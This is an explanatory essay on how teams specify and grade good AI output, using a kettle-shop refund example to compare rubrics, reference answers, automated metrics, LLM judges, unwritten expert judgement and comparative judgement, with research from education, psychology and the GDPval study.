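# Specifying what counts as good AI output: exemplars, rubrics and automated metrics

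## What has to be settled before an output can be graded

A team evaluates an AI system by giving it a set of inputs, collecting the outputs and assigning each one a score or a verdict. Software can now do much of the grading, even for free-form text, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can grade text. But whether a person or software does the grading, somebody first has to specify what a good output is by showing examples, writing down criteria or choosing a quantity to compute. They can also leave the verdict to experts who state no criteria.

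In some tests this work is easy to miss, because whoever wrote the question and its answer key finished it before any model produced an answer. Grading a multiple-choice question, for example, only requires comparing letters. A tutorial from the AI company Anthropic grades questions with a single known answer in one line of code, which checks whether the model's output equals a "golden answer".

Essays, summaries and customer emails come with no such key. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines open-ended evaluations as those with "many possible correct responses", typically in areas where objective grading criteria are hard to define. Teachers have long had the same problem with student work. Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria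 for assessment and grading* that no recipe for such work guarantees high quality, and that explaining why a piece is good takes several criteria together, some of them abstract. At the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote guidance for every open-ended question on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, as they describe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. They typically revised the questions and guidance together over two or three rounds, and took difficulty in grading as a sign that the guidance needed work.

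Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested what happens when LLMs grade without a specification. Six LLM configurations graded the same answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations. They had either the official answer and a list of criteria with levels, only the official answer, or neither. Lin measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, where 1 means that the graders are interchangeable. It was 0.880 with the official answer and criteria, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. With neither, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks, and the official answers, which Lin had slipped in among the others, averaged only 0.957.

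So the graders needed to know what was right, and on these questions the official answer gave them nearly all of that information. Lin had no human graders for comparison, so the figures mainly measure agreement. More importantly for most teams, an examining board had already done the hard part of deciding what was right, but no one publishes official answers to customers' emails.

### A refund request and three replies

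Suppose a shop uses an LLM to draft replies to customers. One customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought 24 days ago. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, and the money arrives in 5 to 7 business days. Here are three drafts.

> Reply A: "Refund approved. Purchase is within 30 days. Money arrives in 5 to 7 business days."

> Reply B: "Thank you for writing, and I'm sorry the kettle wasn't right for you. We give refunds up to 60 days after purchase, so I've approved yours. The money will reach you in 5 to 7 business days."

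> Reply C: "Thank you so much for getting in touch, and I'm really sorry to hear that the kettle wasn't right for you. Choosing a kettle is harder than it looks, and we know how frustrating it is when something you were looking forward to doesn't work out. Let me explain how our refunds work. Every purchase comes with a refund period of 30 days, which starts on the day you buy the item. You bought yours 24 days ago, which means that you still have 6 days left, so you are within the period and I'm happy to say that I've approved your refund. The money will arrive in 5 to 7 business days. Weekends don't count as business days, so please allow for those when you check your account. If you have any other questions about this refund, or about anything else, please write to us at any time. We're always glad to help, and we hope to see you again soon."

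Reply A is correct but curt. Reply C is correct and warm, but uses 162 words to cover what B covers in 37. Reply B is pleasant to read but gets the policy wrong. The error is easy to miss because the customer is entitled to the money under either limit, so the decision is right even though the reason is false. It could cause harm later if the same customer relies on the wrong limit and tries to return a toaster on day 45.

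Is A good enough to send? Rereading it will not settle the matter. The shop has to decide how much friendliness it requires.

### Four decisions that people run together

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on LLMs. They observe that discussions of evaluation often conflate what to evaluate, how to measure it and what counts as acceptable. A fourth decision, who or what applies the test, deserves the same separate treatment.

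A team first has to decide which quality matters. Van der Maden and colleagues call a goal or aspect of a system that is worth assessing a "construct". Their interviewees usually started from a vague word and narrowed it, so that "appropriate" became "appropriate tone and persona for context" and "useful" became "saves money or improves quality". This narrowing is a substantive choice. If a shop defines a useful reply as one that saves money, its customers might disagree. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions for people who use LLMs as graders, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose that a team write down what desirable behaviour is and ask whether the concept should be evaluated at all.

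The next step is to decide how to observe the quality. In an example from van der Maden and colleagues, helpfulness could be measured by task completion rates, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, each of which captures a different part of it. They reserve "metric" for a measurement that a mathematical function turns into a number, so expert judgement is a measurement but not a metric. People do confuse the quality with its measurement. In an earlier interview study by Zhou and colleagues, practitioners asked about their quality goals talked about perplexity, a number that reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may track something they cared about, but it is unlikely to have been the goal itself.

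The level that counts as good enough is another separate choice. Van der Maden and colleagues call this level the criterion. In their example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score (a number between 0 and 1 that combines two kinds of classification error) is the measurement, and "F1 > 0.95" is the criterion. Sadler calls the level a "standard" and uses "criterion" for a property or quality of the work. Sadler's usage is more convenient, so from here on a criterion is a quality that graders look at and a standard is the level of it that an output must reach. Standards depend on the stakes. A kettle shop can tolerate more errors than software that documents clinical conversations, where, according to an interviewee who worked on such software, "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

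Developer documentation uses "criteria" even more loosely. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* gives "safe outputs" as a bad success criterion and offers a better one: a content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic. The better version contains all four decisions, in which the quality is toxicity, the observation is a flag, the standard is 0.1%, and the filter does the grading. It is an improvement because two people could check the claim and get the same result. But the guide replaces safety with toxicity without comment, and dangerous advice in polite language might well pass.

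Last, a grader has to apply the test and assign a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can mark valid answers wrong when they take an unexpected form. People are the usual benchmark for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Models can grade free-form text at scale, but they do not always score the same output the same way.

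An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen print a prompt that casts the model as a scientific helper and explains four grades: fully correct, partially correct, incorrect and no answer. They tell the model to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive but to accept synonyms, show it two graded examples, and end with the question, the guidance and the answer to grade. Almost everything in the prompt is specification. Without the guidance and examples, the judge would be in much the same position as the graders in Lin's third condition. A team that uses a judge like this also needs to calibrate it, which means comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts and adjusting the judge where they differ.

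For the refund replies, the four decisions might come out as follows.

| Decision | Accuracy | Tone | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The reply states the policy correctly | The reply is friendly | The reply is no longer than it needs to be |
| Observation | Compare each statement with the policy | Rate the reply from 1 to 5 | Count the words |
| Standard | No false statements | At least 3 | At most 100 words |
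| Grader | LLM judge | Support manager | Code |

The shop can change one cell without changing the rest of its column. For example, it could have an LLM judge grade tone, or raise the bar from 3 to 4, and it would still be grading tone. On the bottom row, Lin found that with the full scoring guide in place, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between grading models for 0.2%. More expensive judges did no better than cheap ones. If that holds beyond examinations, a team would do better to use its spare time on the upper rows.

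In practice, the choice of grading method tends to influence decisions that should come before it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and it wants them to treat that decision as an explicit step in the design. Chehbouni and colleagues have a related worry, that LLM judges are so easy to set up that a team can have scores before anyone has said what the scores measure.

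A published example shows how easy it is to leave out a decision. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of an agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. Our reply B could pass both checks, since the customer does get the money. An LLM judge also checks whether the agent's response is based on the policy it looked up, which ought to catch B, and whether the agent "showed empathy for customer's frustration". That last item specifies a quality and a grader but leaves unclear how much empathy is enough, such as whether one "sorry" would pass. A good test for such gaps, from the same article, is whether two experts working independently would reach the same pass/fail verdict. Two support managers could easily disagree about reply A.

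### Four forms of specification

The first form is unwritten expert judgement, an expert's overall verdict given without applying stated criteria. It can look quite formal. One designer whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed kept a gigantic spreadsheet of dialogue from a creative-writing assistant and marked each sample out of ten, but chose the mark by asking "does that feel right?" Some teams instead use comparative judgement, in which judges say which of two outputs is better and a ranking is built from their choices. Sadler has argued that criteria fixed in advance cannot replace such judgement. An experienced support manager reading the three replies might say at once that A could be sent with a friendlier first line and B could not be sent at all, without citing a rule for either verdict.

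An exemplar is a concrete output, with or without a grade, that shows what good or bad work looks like. A reference answer is an exemplar written for a particular input so that graders can compare other outputs for that input with it, like the official answers in Lin's experiment. For the refund request, the shop could make a reference answer by changing "60" to "30" in reply B, then ask how close each draft comes to it. But an exemplar doesn't show which of its features matter. Reply A differs from the reference answer in almost everything and reply B only in the number, but the wrong number is the serious fault.

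A rubric is a written list of criteria with rules for turning them into a score or verdict. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for grading with rubrics, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall score, from analytic ones, which score each criterion separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, recommends criteria that are explicit and mutually independent. Independence is hard to achieve even in this example, because mostly the same sentences make reply C both warm and long. If a rubric gave two points for accuracy and one each for tone and length, A and C would tie at three and B would get two. An instance-specific rubric, written for a single input, could require the reply here to confirm that day 24 falls within the 30-day limit. Any rubric will probably need revision, because people's criteria change as they grade outputs, which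 is called criteria drift.

An automated metric is a quantity computed from an output by a fixed procedure, without anyone interpreting a criterion. For the refund replies, code could count the words and search for the phrase "30 days". It would flag C for length and B for the missing phrase, and A would pass both checks. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of an output with that of a reference text. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) note in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that such metrics are quick and cheap but can miss meaning. For example, reply B contains 36 of the 37 words in the kettle shop's reference answer and reply A contains 11, so a simple count of shared words puts the reply with the wrong refund limit far ahead of the correct one.

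## Arguments for and against unwritten expert judgement

A good support manager would notice the wrong refund limit in reply B and reject it, even though it shares more words with the reference answer than reply A does. If the shop trusts her judgement that far, it could show her the drafts and send whatever she approves, without using rubrics or metrics. Researchers have argued for decades over how far to trust such expert judgement, mostly outside AI, in the marking of university coursework and in prediction by psychologists and other professionals. In prediction, researchers can compare an expert's forecast with a formula's.

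### What written standards leave out

Sadler objected to preset marking criteria in 2009. In 2014 he argued more broadly that no written document, from a rubric for one essay to a national benchmark for degrees, can keep a standard constant by itself, however carefully it is worded.

One argument for unwritten expert judgement is that criteria that look separate on paper overlap when a marker tries to apply them carefully. An essay rubric might list relevance, analysis and presentation, and mention "integration" in its descriptions of the levels. Integration has no sharp boundary. If the rubric's writer defines it as how well the parts of an essay combine into a whole, the definition overlaps with other criteria, such as consistency of focus and the progression of ideas, because an essay that loses its focus is also less integrated.

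Words for amounts cause a different problem. Nobody can say where "limited" ends and "moderate" begins, so markers interpret these words to fit the work in front of them. Sadler thinks this is why one rubric can seem to suit first-year and final-year students equally well. Leaving out the amount doesn't help, because if graduates must "possess" a skill, someone still has to decide how much of it counts as possessing it.

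Sadler argues that the natural remedy, adding detail, doesn't work because the new words have the same faults as the old ones. If the kettle shop replaces "friendly" with "warm, respectful and suitably apologetic", it has three fuzzy terms instead of one, plus "suitably", whose meaning can also stretch.

Some criteria also become apparent only when someone reads the work. Experienced assessors stay open to a quality that matters for one piece and hardly any other, which a fixed list would leave out. Reply C includes the line "choosing a kettle is harder than it looks", which the customer might well find patronising. A shop would be unlikely to write "does not imply that the customer struggled to choose a kettle" into its criteria before anyone had read reply C, but a manager can object to the line on reading it. The shop can then add a rule about condescension, but the next bad draft may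 have a different fault.

Sadler accepts that some written standards work. His example is the Australian and New Zealand standard for eye protectors, which runs to 109 pages. To test for medium impact resistance, a tester fires a 6 mm steel ball at set points on the lens and frame at 45 metres per second. The protector fails if the lens cracks through into two or more pieces, if more than 5 mg of material comes off the far side, if the ball goes through, or if anything touches an eye of the dummy head. A protector has to meet every requirement, so good ventilation cannot make up for a lens that shatters. Any competent laboratory can run the test and get the same result, and finer wording would add nothing. The person running the test doesn't have to exercise judgement, although a committee had to choose the thresholds and an employer has to decide whether medium resistance is enough for a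 particular workshop.

Sadler thinks essays belong to a different category from goggles, and that no amount of effort will change this. Refund replies seem to belong partly to each category. The refund limit is a number, like the diameter of the ball, while friendliness is much more like integration.

Sadler's argument has two limits that matter for a team grading AI outputs. First, he wanted standards that would hold across universities, subjects and years. A shop needs only a few managers to agree about one kind of email for perhaps a year, so words whose meanings shift too much for his purpose may be stable enough for the shop's. The shop can check this by having the managers grade the same replies separately. Second, Sadler objects to written standards used alone, but he doesn't recommend that experts rely on memory instead. He accepts the evidence that people are good at comparing two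 things but bad at keeping an absolute standard in mind, and he wants assessors to have a stock of graded work with an explanation of each grade.

### How university markers grade

Experts might still work through written criteria perfectly well in practice. To find out, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each marked two assignments. The aim was to observe what markers do, which can differ from what they say they do.

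In almost every case the lecturer judged the essay as a whole, and nobody marked separate elements and added up the marks. Typically a lecturer noticed features of the essay, placed it in a band such as upper second (the second-highest class of a British degree), and then went back over it to check the band and settle on a percentage. Some went from band to percentage almost at once. Four of the 12 lecturers had no written criteria with them, and two more had criteria but did not use them to decide the grade. Those who consulted criteria mostly did so late. One lecturer had thought throughout that an essay was an upper second, and checked the faculty's grid only when wondering whether it might be a first.

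Two-thirds of the lecturers also judged essays partly against other students' work, although official guidance favours grading against criteria alone. One decided that the first essay's mark was too low compared with the second's and moved the marks further apart. Another gave a student some credit for a passage while noting that the criteria did not cover its subject, which is roughly what Sadler describes.

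The sample was small, half of it came from teacher education, and asking people to mark two essays in a row encourages them to compare the two. But Bloxham, in *Investigating the mismatch between the policy and practice of assessment judgement*, reported the same pattern among a larger group of 25 tutors at three universities, in fields including medicine and art and design. The pattern seems fairly well supported as a description of how experts grade.

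The fact that experts grade by unwritten judgement is only weak evidence that they should. People also estimate distances by eye, but that is not an argument against tape measures. Bloxham and colleagues cautiously suggest that checking a verdict against criteria afterwards may be the only way people can use criteria in complex decisions, and that the results may be good enough.

Written and unwritten standards are also less distinct than the debate suggests. One tutor in the larger group saw no need to consult the written grade descriptions because they were already "rooted in my mind". In *Conceptual acrobatics*, Hudson, Bloxham and colleagues (2017) interviewed 24 external examiners, academics who check the standards of degree programmes at other universities. They found a wide gap between how these examiners talked about standards and the research literature, which increasingly treats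 standards as partly impossible to put into words. Hudson and colleagues wonder whether official pressure for transparency has led academics to contort their language. That may be so, but written standards may also help experienced markers more than the theorists allow.

### Disagreement, halo effects and verdicts nobody can audit

If experts share a standard they cannot put into words, they should agree about the work. Bloxham tested this with 24 experienced assessors from 20 British universities, in psychology, nursing, chemistry and history. Each assessor read five pieces of work in their own subject, all near the border between two grades. The researchers drew out the qualities each assessor noticed, and had them score every piece from 1 to 5 on each quality and grade it.

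The five psychologists who entered marks had four different favourites. Two of the five essays came first with one assessor and last with another. In history, one examiner awarded firsts to three of the five supposedly borderline essays. Rankings should vary most for borderline work, and the assessors complained that they lacked context, such as the level of the course. All five psychologists did put one essay in their top three. A team relying on one of these assessors would still have got a different "best" essay depending on whom it hired.

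Defenders of expert judgement can reply that written criteria do not eliminate the disagreement, and Bloxham's own figures support them. She looked at the 17 qualities that at least four assessors in a subject had named, such as developing an argument, and compared their scores on five pieces of work for each. All the assessors gave roughly the same score in only 9 of the 85 comparisons, and in about half the scores ranged from 1 to 5. So experts who agree on the name of a criterion can still apply it quite differently. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), an essay from a British association for university teaching, describes a president of the British Psychological Society who studied the marking on his own degree programme. Marks were unreliable despite carefully specified assignments and criteria, and second markers made things worse because they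 brought their own standards.

Bloxham, in *‘You can see the quality in front of your eyes’*, cites the education researcher Suellen Shay, who goes further and holds that markers inevitably differ because their perspectives differ, and that this should not count as error. That may be right about history essays, and it might even be right about reply A, where one manager sees efficiency, another sees rudeness, and the shop has to choose. But if one manager approves reply B and another rejects it, they disagree because the first missed the 60, not because their perspectives differ.

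A tired reader might also approve Reply B because it is the most pleasant of the three. Psychologists call it a halo effect when one attractive feature raises a person's opinion of everything else. Overall verdicts are prone to this because the judge doesn't have to assess each quality separately. In a small survey that Times Higher Education described, tutors gave higher marks on average to essays in 12-point type than in 10-point type, though presumably none of them would have defended type size as a criterion.

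Even a sound judgement is hard to use if nobody else can inspect it. Bloxham accepts that the official account of marking poorly describes what markers do, but concludes that unwritten judgement cannot meet demands for reliability, transparency and fairness. She doubts that anyone would be satisfied by being told that the markers know their subject. She also points out that when a standard exists only in people's heads, it is hard to tell whether it has drifted.

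For example, suppose the support manager passes a curt reply in March and rejects a similar one in June. Her standard may have risen, or she may have been in a worse mood. The other drafts may also have improved, so that a curt one now stands out. This could easily happen if she compares drafts with one another, as two-thirds of the lecturers did. Without a record of her reasons, the shop cannot tell whether its software got worse.

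Unwritten judgement also takes a lot of the expert's time. If the shop drafts 500 replies a day and the manager spends a minute on each, she needs more than eight hours to read them all. She would have to start again every time somebody changed the model or its instructions. The shop would also lose the standard when she left, because she never wrote it down.

### Experts against formulas

The strongest evidence against unwritten judgement comes from outside education. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and violence. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

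Later reviews supported Meehl's conclusion. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found that formal methods almost always matched or outperformed human judgement. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Formal methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, so their advantage was consistent but often not large.

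In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argues that a crude formula can beat a professional because experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. His best example is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, coded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

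Even a crude formula can beat expert judgement. Dawes studied graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whose teachers later rated how well they had done. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the teachers' ratings. A formula that gave equal weight to an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is rough, because the committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students. But Dawes knew of no study in which unaided judgement beat a statistical method that had the same information.

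Part of the explanation is inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test, and used each clinician's own diagnoses to estimate how much weight that person gave to each part of the test. For 26 of the 29, a formula with those weights diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician did. The formula used the same test scores as the clinician but combined them in the same way every time.

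If this carries over to the kettle shop, the manager should say whether each reply gets the policy right, how friendly it is and whether it rambles. A fixed rule, rather than the manager, should then combine those judgements into an overall verdict.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a pattern the expert has learned. This works only if the situation contains cues that reliably go with what the expert is judging, and the expert has had enough chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

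Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. By contrast, long-range political forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers in a study by Philip Tetlock, most likely because the events are too complex for anyone to predict.

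Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true. The support manager could have a milder version of this problem. If she rejects every curt reply, she will never find out whether customers mind them.

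An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that her judgement is accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each of them. He kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. Confidence often depends on whether the evidence fits together, which can happen even when the evidence is weak.

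Some research is more favourable to expert judges of quality. In a review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, admissions officers and personnel selectors. He thought it helped if the thing being judged did not change, which is true of a draft email. However, few people are expert across their whole job. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The manager may likewise be excellent at judging whether a reply gets refund policy right, since she can look up the answer, decent at predicting what will make customers write back angrily, and no better than anyone else at predicting what will make them quietly shop elsewhere.

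The nurses' case also complicates Sadler's position. Interviewers asked the nurses about particular incidents and drew out the cues they had used, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. Researchers then built a training programme for new nurses around this work. So with help, experts can put into words at least some of what they cannot explain when asked directly. This is compatible with Sadler's view that explanations work well when they refer to actual cases, and a list of warning signs is less than a full standard. But a shop whose manager "just knows" can still learn more by asking her about particular replies.

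### When nothing happens afterwards

Nearly all of this evidence depends on having an outcome to check the expert against, such as how long the patients lived or whether the babies had infections. There is no similar check on whether reply A was good enough to send. If "good enough" just means that the support manager would approve it, she cannot be wrong, and a formula can at best match her. A defender of unwritten judgement could fairly say that Meehl's findings are about forecasting and have little to do with taste.

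The objection weakens the accuracy figures but not the finding about inconsistency, which the shop can check without knowing outcomes. It can slip some old drafts into the manager's pile and count how often she changes her verdict, such as by approving a reply on Monday and rejecting the same one on Friday.

Dawes also considered cases where the outcome can't be measured. For example, a university might want to admit students who will flourish in their profession, but nobody can define flourishing precisely, and observing it would take decades. He suggests choosing features that almost certainly predict the outcome and adding them up rather than relying on intuition. This assumes that experts combine information badly in these cases too, which seems a reasonable extrapolation from their poor performance where researchers could check.

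His Oregon study resembles the grading of outputs more than it first appears to, because the outcome being predicted was the teachers' overall opinion of each student, typically averaged over five or six teachers. So the formula beat one group of experts at predicting the unwritten verdicts of another. A shop could copy this by having several managers read a sample of replies without hurrying, then testing any quicker method against their pooled opinion. But the formula's advocates would then be relying on unwritten judgement as their standard.

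Adding up scores also has a weakness that an experienced manager doesn't share. Dawes's method suits features where more is always better, or always worse, whatever the other features are. Length doesn't fit this pattern, since reply A is too curt at 15 words and reply C is too long at 162. Friendliness improves a correct reply, but in a reply with the wrong refund limit it mostly makes the error easier to miss. A fixed rule can handle such errors by rejecting any reply with a false statement before adding up scores, but only if someone has thought to include that step.

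### Which written criteria survive Sadler's argument

Sadler holds that his conclusion applies however detailed a description is, but his examples are mostly graded descriptors and broad qualities. The question "Does the reply give the refund period as 30 days?" contains no vague term for an amount or a quality. Two managers might disagree about a draft that said "about a month", but such disagreements would be rare. The question is more like the steel-ball test than the word "moderate", and the eye-protector standard is itself largely a list of yes-or-no tests.

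A yes-or-no question such as "Is the reply friendly?" can still hide a threshold, as "possesses skill" does. A better test is whether the grader can answer without first asking "how much?" "Does the reply thank the customer?" passes that test. Narrow questions like this are easier to agree on because they leave things out, so a reply could thank the customer and still be rude to her.

University markers seem to have found a use for narrow questions without planning to. When Bloxham and colleagues saw lecturers use criteria while reading an essay, the lecturers were checking that it contained a particular element. One lecturer ticked off the student's explanation of why she had chosen the Vikings as a topic, and judged the quality of that explanation as part of the overall verdict.

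Sadler's point about criteria that emerge with the work applies to every list of narrow questions. A draft could state the policy correctly, thank the customer, stay under 100 words and still hint that she broke the kettle herself. Failing a check is therefore a much better reason to reject a reply than passing every check is to send it. The shop could let code or a model apply the checks and have the manager read a sample of the replies that pass, noting her reason whenever she rejects one.

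Graded descriptors have a more serious problem. The shop's standard for tone was at least 3 out of 5, and two managers can both accept it and still disagree about whether reply A meets it. Deciding together which actual replies are a 3 would probably help them more than rewording the description of a 3.

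## Collecting expert verdicts by comparing outputs

Two managers who disagree on whether reply A scores a 2 or a 3 for tone may still agree that it is better than reply B. Comparative judgement uses such comparisons to record unwritten expert judgement in a form that other people can count and check.

Suppose the kettle shop has rewritten the instructions for its assistant and wants to know whether the replies are better. It could have the old and new versions each reply to the same 50 customer emails, then show several managers each pair of drafts side by side. The managers shouldn't know which version wrote which draft, since whoever rewrote the instructions will probably hope that the new version wins. The shop should also vary which version's draft appears on the left, in case some managers favour one side. Each manager should choose before hearing what the others think.

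Even if the shop gives no criteria, it still has to decide what to ask, because the question determines what is being compared. Reply C would beat reply A on "Which reply is friendlier?" but might not on "Which reply would you rather send?"

### Measuring without a ruler

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities for which there is no measuring instrument, such as the excellence of handwriting. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone used this inconsistency to build a scale. Two specimens are far apart on the scale if people prefer one of them 95% of the time, and close together if the figure is 55%.

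His law turns the share of choices into a distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale. x₁₂ is the share of judgements that favour the first specimen, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much people's impressions of each specimen vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions when someone sees both specimens together. In the simplest case, σ₁ and σ₂ are equal and r is zero, so the distance between the specimens is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of σ. A specimen that wins 67% of the time is then about 0.62 units ahead.

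The correlation r helps explain why comparing can work better than scoring. Someone in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, so the mood largely cancels out. A manager who would score every reply a point higher on a Monday might still prefer the same reply from a pair. Comparison can also distort judgments, because an unusually good specimen tends to make the one next to it look worse, but Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex material such as handwriting.

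The law describes one person making the same comparison many times. Few managers would agree to do that, so in practice a shop asks several people to make the comparison once each. Thurstone considered this safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Reply A is curt, which could easily split a group in this way.

Outputs that divide opinion cause another problem, which Thurstone described in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927. Suppose two specimens are equally good on average, but judges agree about the first and disagree widely about the second. The first might beat a third, worse specimen 90% or 95% of the time, and the second only 70% or 80%. Judging quality by win rates alone would wrongly rank the first above the second.

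### Turning choices into a scale

The usual formula today is a simpler one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

chance that X beats Y = strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

Suppose 15 managers compare every pair of the three refund replies. C beats A 10 times, A beats B 10 times and C beats B 12 times. Some managers presumably missed the wrong refund limit in B. Software then finds the strengths that make these choices most probable, which are 4 for C, 2 for A and 1 for B. The fit is exact in this tidy example. C should beat A 4 ÷ 6 of the time, or 10 times in 15, and should beat B 4 ÷ 5 of the time, or 12 times in 15.

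Only the ratios between strengths matter, since 40, 20 and 10 would predict the same choices. Researchers often take logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal steps, and set the average to zero, so a score of zero means only average among whatever the shop compared. This puts C at 0.69, A at 0 and B at −0.69.

With this model, nobody has to compare every pair. A day's 500 drafts would make 124,750 pairs, but if D has often beaten A and A has often beaten B, the model can estimate how D would do against B. It needs only enough comparisons to connect all the outputs. A team can also give a strength to each version of its assistant instead of each reply, and pool the experts' choices across many customer emails.

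The drawback of this simplicity is that each output gets a single score on one scale. If managers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the model would give all three the same score, even if no manager thought they were equally good. The model also has no separate term for how much opinions of an output vary, so Thurstone's warning about specimens that divide the judges still applies.

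### How many judges, and what they share

Several mediocre judges can produce a good ranking together. Suppose one of two replies is better and each manager picks it 67% of the time. If the managers err independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time with three managers, 86% with nine and 96% with 25.

However, independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, if all nine managers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 67% of the time, no more often than a single manager.

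Real groups are likely to fall in between. For example, suppose all the managers prefer longer replies. On three-quarters of the pairs this preference does no harm, and each manager is right 80% of the time. On the other quarter the longer reply is worse, and each manager is right only 28% of the time. Each manager is still right 67% of the time overall. But the majority of nine is right about 98% of the time on the easy pairs and 8% of the time on the rest, or 75% overall. Hiring more managers would barely change that, because the majority is already right on nearly all the easy pairs, and a larger group would be wrong even more often on the hard ones.

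Agreement between the managers would not expose the problem. Two independent managers who are each right 67% of the time agree on about 56% of pairs, while two managers who share the taste for length agree on about 66%. The biased group would look more reliable, even though its majority verdicts are worse.

### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, used blind comparison on a large scale. It collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by experienced professionals, and graded models on 220 of them. For each task, people from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional and the others by AI models, and ranked the work. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine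 comparisons per model per task. A comparison took over an hour on average. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, though this result is now well out of date.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, because changing it would have changed the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have guessed which piece the human had made. The kettle shop would have less trouble comparing two versions of the same assistant, unless the new version had a recognizable habit, such as opening every email with "Thank you so much".

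Human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time when Patwardhan and colleagues asked them to compare a model's work with a human's. Two graders who gave the same verdict counted as full agreement, a tie and a clear preference as half, and opposite preferences as none. Graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time, so 70.8% is better than chance but far from consensus.

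The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, only about five points below the rate at which human graders agreed with each other. It agreed less with them about work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. Human graders also agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. A team whose assistant is improving can therefore expect its judges to agree less over time, even if they judge as carefully as before.

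GDPval's graders also had to explain their choices, which helped the researchers find problems that they could not have identified from win rates alone. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the explanations, they found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its layouts. The black squares that had marred more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

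### When experts barely agree

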